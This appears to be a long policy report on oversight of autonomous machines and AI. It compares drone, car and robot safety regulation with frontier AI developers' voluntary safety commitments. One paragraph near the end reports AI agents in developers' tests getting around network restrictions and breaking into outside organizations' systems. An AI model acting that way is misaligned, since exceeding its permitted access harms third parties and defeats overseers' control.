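Among the rules still in progress, the FAA's proposed Part 108 for drones is the strongest candidate for capture. An FAA committee that included Amazon and Wing recommended giving drones priority over some low-flying aircraft that do not broadcast their position, and the agency then proposed a version of this. Away from busy airports and city centres, the proposal would spare drone companies the cost of detecting those aircraft and leave more of the risk with the aircraft's pilots.

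The proposal drew about 3,100 comments, more than half of which discussed right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). There were roughly 60 times as many comments as people who attend an F38 meeting. *Flying* reports that pilots' organizations strongly opposed the change, while the drone industry generally supported the wider permissions.

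Many commenters wanted the FAA to require transmitters on low-flying crewed aircraft, including cheaper portable ones. The FAA had considered requiring them below 500 feet but had not proposed it because of the cost. A smaller group thought drone companies should pay more of the cost of sharing the airspace. Other objections came from people with little influence over technical standards. According to DroneXL, Pilot Institute warned that small operators would lose the waivers they rely on and could not afford the automated systems the rule favours. News organizations feared they could not fly these drones over cities.

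In January 2026 the FAA held two listening sessions for drone makers and industry associations. It then reopened public comment for 14 days and refused to extend the period, as AVweb's *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period* reports. The agency reasonably noted that the public had already had 60 days to comment on the same topics, but the sessions let the industry speak to officials, which written comments do not.

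Interested groups can also request meetings with the White House office reviewing the final rule (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The published text will show whether the pilots' objections changed it. Even if they did, Part 108 would leave many technical details to standards committees, where the pilots would need their own engineers and the money to send them.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

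Strict approval before sale can also fail if the company supplies the people who check its work. The FAA must certify every new airliner design, but it has too few engineers to examine everything. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the agency lets selected Boeing employees review designs and test results on its behalf while Boeing still pays them. The FAA can keep the most critical items for its own staff or delegate more of them as it gains confidence.

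The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. FAA staff responsible for pilot training did not know about this change and agreed that pilots' manuals need not mention the software. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

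Part of this failure was deception rather than capture. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. But a House committee's 2020 investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees who did delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure. The industry had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it weeks before the first crash.

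The 737 MAX case therefore meets all three parts of the test better than anything in the record on self-driving cars or drones. The capture was still weak, meaning that the rule remains worth having. No major US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025, partly because of certification. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

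### Which route is more exposed

Industry expertise is a good reason to have company engineers on a standards committee, but not to let them outvote everyone else. Marchant, who chairs a standards working group, cites a 1965 claim by the plaintiffs' lawyer Harry Philo that industry standards were an attempt to protect profits. Philo still thought they were useful to both sides in court. Expertise can also come from outside the manufacturers. The World Economic Forum's *The Autonomous Vehicle Governance Ecosystem* (2021) credits Philip Koopman, of the safety firm Edge Case Research, with significant technical contributions to UL 4600.

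Standards committees are probably more exposed to industry influence than agencies are. Affected companies can afford to attend, outsiders often cannot, and no statute defines the public interest for a committee. Yet the worst documented harm occurred under a public agency, because only an agency could declare the 737 MAX fit to fly. Part 108 would combine the two weaknesses, since makers would declare that their drones meet standards that other makers helped to write.

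Opponents with money and a reason to object have been the most effective safeguard against capture. Rival companies helped defeat GM's bills, and unions have helped stall driverless-car legislation in at least eight states this year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). But the unions were also protecting jobs, and blocking a car that crashes less than human drivers would not make roads safer. Rivals can also become allies, and GM, Uber and Waymo now all belong to the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association.

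Transparency has helped less than it could because it often comes too late. The public saw the Arizona emails only after someone had died. But NHTSA had to publish its reasons when it rejected carmakers' requests to weaken the automatic braking standard, so outsiders could judge the dispute before the rule took effect. Standards bodies could also publish their ballots and their reasons for rejecting objections. They could pay the travel costs of pilots, workers and pedestrians' groups, who have the most to lose from a weak standard and are least able to spend three weeks a year in meetings.

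## Comparisons between countries

Most American carmakers and robot builders can sell a product without a regulator's prior approval. In much of Europe and Asia, an authority must approve a car before it goes on sale. Comparing the two systems provides a rough test of the common claims that prior approval delays useful machines and that it prevents harm. The difference is smaller for robots, because European law usually lets manufacturers certify their own products.

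### The European Union's approval procedure

The EU has had a type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under Regulation 2022/1426. The approval authority assesses the manufacturer as well as the car. *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, a page from Germany's vehicle authority (KBA), lists a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system among the preconditions. The authority or its technical service then checks the driving system through documents and tests. An approval from one member state is valid in all of them, but each country's traffic law determines where a driverless car may operate.

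The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative safety target. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this target, a company would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars working ten hours a day would take five and a half years to drive that long. No company could therefore prove before launch that it meets the target, so approval depends on simulations, selected tests and a written safety argument.

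The procedure also limits sales. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), it is a small-series scheme, so companies can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the EU. In March 2026 the Commission decided to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h. A related act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, opens unlimited-series approval to driver assistance systems.

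Under the valet parking rules, approval can depend heavily on the manufacturer's choices. The car must avoid hitting anything in its path, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The authority sets the pass mark and can ask for more scenarios, so a careful examiner could reject a system that overlooked small children, but a less careful one might test only what the manufacturer had specified.

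### The UN regulation on driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, says the draft took about ten years and relies on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, record safety data and keep monitoring its cars after launch. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

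The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries in the 1958 agreement, including Japan, Britain and EU members, will accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the secretary of the working group that drafted them gave the date as January 2027. The 1958 agreement's version will be UN Regulation 185, according to drafting notes on GlobalAutoRegs.

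Mutual recognition saves a manufacturer from repeating the same tests in each country. But if the rules set no numerical threshold, the manufacturer can also look for a lenient examiner, as companies can when they hire private certifiers. Other countries can challenge an approval only if they find something wrong with it. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology.

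### Britain's unused permits

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar safety standard, that of a careful and competent human driver. It makes a company answerable for how an authorized car drives, and makes it a crime to withhold or falsify important safety information. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in late 2027 and has already opened one part, a permit scheme for passenger services.

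*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that on 3 September Uber and the British developer Wayve opened a paid robotaxi service in London, in which each car still has a licensed driver. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a driver. The service, London's first, did not use the new permits, which had allowed driverless trials since 15 May. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of an application for one.

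Popa says the driver is there because of the law rather than the technology. That explains why these cars need a driver, but not why Uber and Wayve chose the older licence. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames city politics and infighting at TfL, but also technical problems.

The permit process was unfinished too. The national government issues the permits, but TfL must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that TfL had promised guidance on its decisions but had not said when it would be published, so applicants could not know what TfL would require. The committee was also unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complicated streets. That doubt is reasonable, but resolving it requires evidence from driving in London.

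### China before and after the Xiaomi crash

China requires national approval of each car model, and cities issue permits for robotaxis in stages, usually starting with a safety driver aboard. National guidance from 2023 calls for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, restricting them to certain roads and to maximum speeds of 50 and 80 km/h.

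These approvals did not prevent a fatal crash involving a Level 2 system. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi, the car warned the driver and began to slow, and the driver took over, but a few seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. Three university students died.

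The government responded quickly. On 16 April the industry ministry called in carmakers, warned them against exaggerating driver assistance in advertising, and told them not to test unfinished software on customers. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for these systems, which would require driver monitoring and performance tests and would apply to new models from 2027. That month Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s to update their software because their motorway assistance might not cope with some extreme situations.

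The Anhui crash and another in Chengdu that October also drew attention to electric door handles that may not open after an impact. Early in 2026 the ministry issued a binding standard requiring mechanical door releases on new models from 2027. The standard came less than a year after the first crash, whereas NHTSA's automatic braking rule came two and a half years after the law that ordered it. China can evidently write vehicle rules much faster than the United States, though a door handle is easier to specify than an emergency braking system. China's faster process also gives companies and the public fewer opportunities to challenge a rule in court.

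### Does approval delay deployment?

| Place | Permission for a driverless service | Service in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | National vehicle approval and city permits | Large fleets in several cities |
| Zagreb, Croatia | National clearance; city rules must change before paid driverless rides | Driverless rides on a limited network; 30 cars planned |
| London | National permit with TfL's consent | Paid rides with a driver aboard |
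| Japan | Vehicle approval and a local operating permit | Mostly small shuttle services on fixed routes |
| United States | No general federal approval; permits in some states | Large fleets in several cities |

China is the best evidence that large-scale deployment can happen under an approval requirement. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States combined in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. The count does not show which country's fleet grew faster. But China achieved large-scale deployment while requiring permits, helped by cheap electric cars, large domestic investors and city governments that wanted the industry.

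Europe has far fewer robotaxis. The Star's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) reports that the Croatian company Verne had ten cars in Zagreb when it opened to selected customers in April, initially with operators aboard. *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026) describes the first fully driverless passenger rides in September, along a 22-kilometre route to the airport. Croatia allowed these rides under its own rules.

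Verne and its Chinese partner, Pony.ai, want more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe, and Popa presents the 1,500 limit as an obstacle. However, the limit applies to each vehicle type every year, so the partners could register 2,000 cars of a single type within two calendar years. The limit cannot explain why Zagreb has so few robotaxis. It could still deter a company from building a factory that needs much higher volumes to pay for itself. Even so, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA planned to build about 500 driverless shuttles during 2026, according to *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026).

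Local permission is a more immediate obstacle for Verne. Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026) reports that the driverless service would begin with company employees and open to the public in 2027, with 30 cars and over 100 kilometres of routes. Antunović's *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* (2026) reports that Zagreb must amend a city decision before Verne can sell rides without an operator. The city does not propose to limit the cars to particular streets or districts, so the amendment could open most of Zagreb to them at once.

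In some cases the rules were ready before the cars. A UN official quoted in The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) compared this with electric vehicles, which also had rules before they reached the market. Japan approved a Level 3 Honda in 2020, and Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021, eighteen months before California gave it a permit. Official approval may give carmakers worried about liability a reason to launch.

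Automated valet parking is the clearest European case of the law delaying a technology. Before the Commission could lift its limit in 2026, it had to wait for changes to UN rules on steering and braking, and then write extra safety tests. When it lifted the limit, it acknowledged that systems suitable for large-scale production were already available. In other cases, the law is one of several causes of delay. Digital Journal's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) describes European trials as seven years behind schedule, but American robotaxis also arrived much later than their developers had promised.

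### Does approval prevent harm?

Europe has too few driverless cars to compare their safety with that of Waymo's cars in America. If Verne's planned 30 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 1.1 million miles in a year. Over that distance, average human drivers would have about four injury crashes, according to the benchmark for Waymo's American cities, and Waymo's cars would have fewer than one. A year without injury crashes would therefore suggest that Verne's cars were safer than average drivers, but not show whether they were as safe as Waymo's.

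China has enough autonomous cars for a comparison but does not publish a list of individual crashes like the one NHTSA offers for download. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report performance, which may improve the evidence, but only if authorities publish the reports along with mileage.

Relative to population, more than twice as many people die on American roads as on European ones. Europe's type approval may account for some of the gap, but national death rates cannot show how much, because Americans also drive further and are less likely to wear seat belts, and streets and enforcement differ.

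The American record shows that binding standards can work without prior approval. NHTSA's *Workshop on Governance of the Safety of Automated Vehicles*, a summary of a 2016 meeting, cites the agency's estimate that technologies required by federal standards had saved more than 600,000 lives since the 1960s. Carmakers certified those vehicles themselves, without an official examining each model first. Some would have fitted seat belts and airbags anyway, so only some of those lives can be credited to the standards.

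Approval before sale also misses dangers that the tests do not cover. China approved the Xiaomi SU7 when it had no mandatory performance standard for motorway driving assistance. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests in both Europe and the United States but polluted far more on the road. After that scandal, the EU added checks on cars already on sale, requiring each member state to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations. Such checks matter even more for driving software because it can change after approval.

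### European drones and their class marks

European drone law sorts flights by risk. The "open" category covers drones under 25 kilograms flown within the pilot's sight and below 120 metres, and pilots need no permission for each flight. Riskier flights, including most of those beyond the pilot's sight, fall into the "specific" category. For these, the operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and in the air, and usually needs authorization from the national aviation authority. The "certified" category covers uses such as carrying passengers, and its rules resemble those for crewed aircraft.

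The EU also regulates the drone itself more closely than the United States does. A drone first sold since January 2024 generally needs a class mark, from C0 to C4, to fly in the open category. The mark determines how close to people the drone may fly. An independent body must assess drones in the middle classes. Makers of the lightest and heaviest classes can declare conformity themselves if they follow harmonised standards, which are European standards the Commission has recognised for this purpose.

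A European C0 drone, which weighs less than 250 grams, must be unable to climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point. This requirement addresses flying too high, the most common violation found near American airports. Some heavier European classes may instead let the pilot choose the limit, which offers weaker protection. DJI's default limit in the American study was about four times the C0 limit, so European pilots of light drones should break the height limit less often than Americans do. Researchers could test this with the same radio receivers on both continents, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

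European law is less strict about restricted areas. It requires drones in the middle classes to warn a pilot who is about to enter one, but not to stop. DJI's voluntary no-fly zones were stricter than this requirement, so the company was free to replace them with warnings in Europe, as it later did in the United States.

Britain made drone registration and a theory test compulsory in November 2019, as Winfield and Studley note. Neither measure has produced a reliable accident rate, because European and British authorities, like the FAA, do not know how many hours most drones fly. Counts of drone sightings near European airports have the same faults as American ones. They rose sharply during the security alarms of late 2025, and many reports remained unconfirmed.

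### European robots and the presumption of conformity

Europe's approach to industrial robots is co-regulation. The EU's machinery law sets binding essential requirements, for example that a machine must not start unexpectedly and that guards must keep people away from dangerous moving parts. The maker assesses the risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Most robots need no outside approval. A robot arm sold on its own counts as partly completed machinery, so the integrator usually makes the declaration for the finished installation.

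Harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity. If an integrator builds a welding cell to the European version of ISO 10218, and the Commission has listed that standard in the EU's Official Journal, inspectors must presume that the cell meets the essential requirements the standard covers. They can still act if they find a danger, but they must show what is wrong. An integrator may use its own design instead, but must prove that it is equally safe.

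The standard has a different legal role in the United States, where OSHA mainly uses it as evidence against an employer that ignored a hazard. European law favors companies that follow the standard, even before anyone is hurt. This gives small integrators a strong reason to adopt it even if no inspector visits. It also makes a gap in the standard more serious, since the law still favors a company that follows it exactly.

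The EU's new Machinery Regulation will replace the existing directive from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). Machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour learned from data will need an independent assessment. Someone who modifies a machine in a way that creates a new danger, even if only by changing its software, can become subject to the manufacturer's duties. This would cover a technician who edits a robot's program if the edit made new guards necessary.

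Market surveillance is the weak point of any system based on declarations. National authorities can order a dangerous machine off the market, and the EU publishes alerts about unsafe products. But the number of alerts depends on how many products officials check, and a drone is much easier to buy and test than a robot cell built for one factory. Unless officials test random samples, the alerts cannot show what share of machines comply. Oversight also has a gap in private homes. Winfield and Studley point out that Britain's workplace safety regulator covers care robots in hospitals but not the same robots in homes, where no agency is responsible for investigating accidents.

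### Robot deaths in Germany, South Korea and Japan

Unlike the United States, Japan and South Korea have binding rules specifically for industrial robots. Japanese employers must generally fence off a running robot and give special training to people who program or inspect one. Since 2013, they have been allowed to omit the fence if a risk assessment shows that the robot poses no danger. South Korea requires suppliers to declare that a robot meets safety standards, and employers to have robots inspected regularly after installation.

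Robots still kill workers under these regimes. In 2015 a robot crushed a young contractor at a Volkswagen plant in Germany while he was helping set it up inside its safety cage. In 2023 a robot at a South Korean vegetable-packing centre seized a man who was checking its sensor and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Neither man was doing production work, which is also true of most Americans killed by robots.

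These cases do not show how Germany, South Korea and Japan compare with the United States. None of the three has a data series that uses the same definition as the American count of about two robot deaths a year. Workers' exposure to robots also differs, since South Korea has more than three times as many robots per factory worker as the United States. Even with perfect records, deaths would be too rare for a quick answer. If another country had as many robots as the United States and half as many deaths, researchers would need about 23 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

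Non-fatal injuries are common enough to compare sooner, but countries count them differently. American employers record an injury that keeps someone off work for one day, while the EU's statistics include only absences of more than three days and Japan's main series only those of four or more. The same factory with the same accidents would therefore appear safer in Europe or Japan than in the United States.

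## Voluntary commitments by developers of general AI models

General AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight safety commitments from seven developers, and nine more companies signed later. In Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would decide whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. Like the carmakers' braking pledge, these pledges put voluntary coordination first, but they contained nothing as easy to check as the share of new cars with automatic brakes.

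### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met them by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the decisions, and the team discussed the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators.

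| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 53% |
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies made no image or audio models and mostly received credit anyway. The lowest score concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards, yet ten companies published no adequate evidence of protecting them. The average in the study's abstract is lower, at 17%, apparently because Palantir is counted there as zero but has full marks in the results table.

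These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons to say little about its security. They also cannot show that the pledge changed any company's behaviour. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but doing so also helps to advertise them. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. They were also in the first group to sign, so they may have been more committed from the start.

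### Scores on the Seoul frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised a framework but not published one.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework |
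|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Salesforce | 50% | – |
| Palantir | 47% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Scale AI | 40% | – |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% each | – |
| Apple | 13% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| xAI | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
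| Naver | – | 10% |

Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for unknown risks. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

Low scores are not surprising when a young industry is measured against an ideal, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the companies' best practices combined would have scored 75%. Appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science, so technical uncertainty is a weak justification for that gap. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI, which produced the study, helped write G42's framework.

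A developer with a good framework may still break its commitments. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public document on a model's tests and limits.

### Commitments revised and dropped

Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them at will. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. When the 173 new commitments are included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes.

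In their explanations, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the changes, and weakenings were harder to spot than improvements. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold as AI that greatly accelerates AI research, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to "historical rates", though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

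The most important reversal came from Anthropic in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons:

1. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
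2. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had made little progress.
3. Some safeguards for more capable models would need help from governments and other developers. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls protecting weights against the most capable states "currently not possible".

An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, point out that the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Their concerns eased after they studied the change, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards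 and promised regular reports on risk. However, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment.

The decision fits the ten-firm game, in which a firm that expects no rule gains by leaving a costly pledge. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve, so indifference to safety is an unlikely explanation. The policy did produce results while the company could afford them. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It has kept those protections but gave up the promise that could have made it lose its place in the market.

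### From pledges to laws

The EU has chosen co-regulation. Its AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general models, and its Code of Practice offers an accepted way to meet them. Zhu explains that signatories must review their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The first signatories, in the summer of 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that refuse the code, unlike a voluntary pledge, which places no obligations on a company that leaves it.

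California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million. This resembles the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, but the law does not require the government to approve the framework first, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Zhu found no clear sign that the law made revisions more transparent, but had too few revisions to measure its effect.

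New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under the terms that Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed it in December 2025, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. These fines are small compared with the industry's spending commitments. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that one company, Anthropic, has made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion.

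Congress has passed nothing comparable. A draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden state AI laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also sought uniform national standards. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

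*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals now under discussion. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
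- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organizations to verify safety, much like the private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020.

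The White House has returned to pledges. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that missing a date carries no penalty. The dates make the promise easy to check, but if each company picks and pays its own auditor, the audits will have the weakness that the experiment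 in Gujarat exposed.

### How AI models differ from machines on roads and in factories

| Question | Cars, drones and industrial robots | General AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders measure performance? | Often; a car either stops before a dummy or hits it | Partly; tests for dangerous abilities can be ambiguous |
| Do exposure data exist? | Good for Waymo, poor for drones and robots | Developers can log use of models they host, but not of downloaded copies |
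| How many firms must agree? | Twenty carmakers covered over 99% of the US market | Every leading developer, in several countries |
| Who can stop deployment? | Permit authorities, the FAA, and NHTSA through recalls | The developer; the European Commission within the EU; no US regulator with a specific statutory power |
| What is the harm like? | Mostly local, and often frequent enough to count | Frequent smaller harms, and possibly rare, very large ones |
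| How fast does the product change? | Years for a robot arm, weeks for driving software | Months or less |

The statistical methods that worked for Waymo don't work for rare, very large harms. If developers released 100 advanced models without a catastrophe, a regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe per release was below about 3%, and even that conclusion assumes the next model is like the previous ones.

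Smaller incidents can give earlier warning of serious harm, as crashes that trigger airbags do for road deaths. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the episode, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure thus helped uncover failures at Anthropic, which is a strong argument for making such reports compulsory.

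Agreement also has to cover more of the world than it did for brakes. A carmaker that sells only in Japan does not endanger drivers in Ohio, but a model that helps someone attack computers can do damage anywhere. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records a separate safety commitment that an industry alliance organized among Chinese companies. This second pledge helps, but neither group of companies can enforce the other's pledge.

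The power to stop a model is the least settled point. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders can warn most laboratories but cannot stop them. The White House may be an informal exception, since Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. An informal veto depends on who is in office and gives companies no published test to meet.

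### Speed and expertise against competition

The best argument for voluntary coordination before binding rules is that it gave legislators something to copy. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. California's law, which builds on these documents, took effect more than two years later. Developers also knew which tests were feasible because they had run them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, a form of shared testing that would have been difficult to design from outside. AI models change so fast that a detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have become outdated quickly. Anthropic revised its framework three times in the three months after version 3.0.

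Competition is the strongest reason not to rely on voluntary commitments alone. In September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said publicly that the pace of AI development was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Such statements from firms inside a voluntary arrangement make it hard to argue that voluntary restraint will be enough.

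Outsiders cannot see most of the effort that developers put into meeting their commitments, so a company can cut the time it spends on safety tests without anyone outside noticing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that laboratories also design their own commitments, define the risks and select the evaluation criteria.

The third objection concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can correct a model on its own servers, much as Waymo updates its fleet, but it cannot recall copies on other people's computers, so a safety check after release comes too late. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that controls that work through commercial providers do not reach those copies.

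### Which lessons transfer

The lessons about pledges transfer best to general AI models. A pledge needs a number or a date that outsiders can use to check each company. "Empowering trust and safety teams", one of the White House commitments, has neither. Here too, a regulator should assign auditors or recheck a sample of their work to guard against leniency. Crash reporting also transfers, including its broad definition of when a company has notice of an incident. Regulatory capture is a danger here as well, since agencies will need experts and the developers employ most of them.

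American vehicle regulation is a poor guide for decisions about releasing AI models. Self-certification backed by recalls is tolerable when each failure injures a few people and the remaining vehicles can be fixed by a garage or a software update. A model that could cause a very large harm, or whose weights the developer plans to publish, needs a check before release by someone with the power to refuse. Aircraft certification is a better guide, although AI evaluators do not yet have tests as dependable as those used for aircraft wings.

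The braking pledge could work even if some carmakers were late to meet it, because one carmaker's delay did not make its rivals' brakes worse. But a single careless AI developer could undo much of what its competitors' caution achieved, so a high average score across the industry would be weak evidence of safety.
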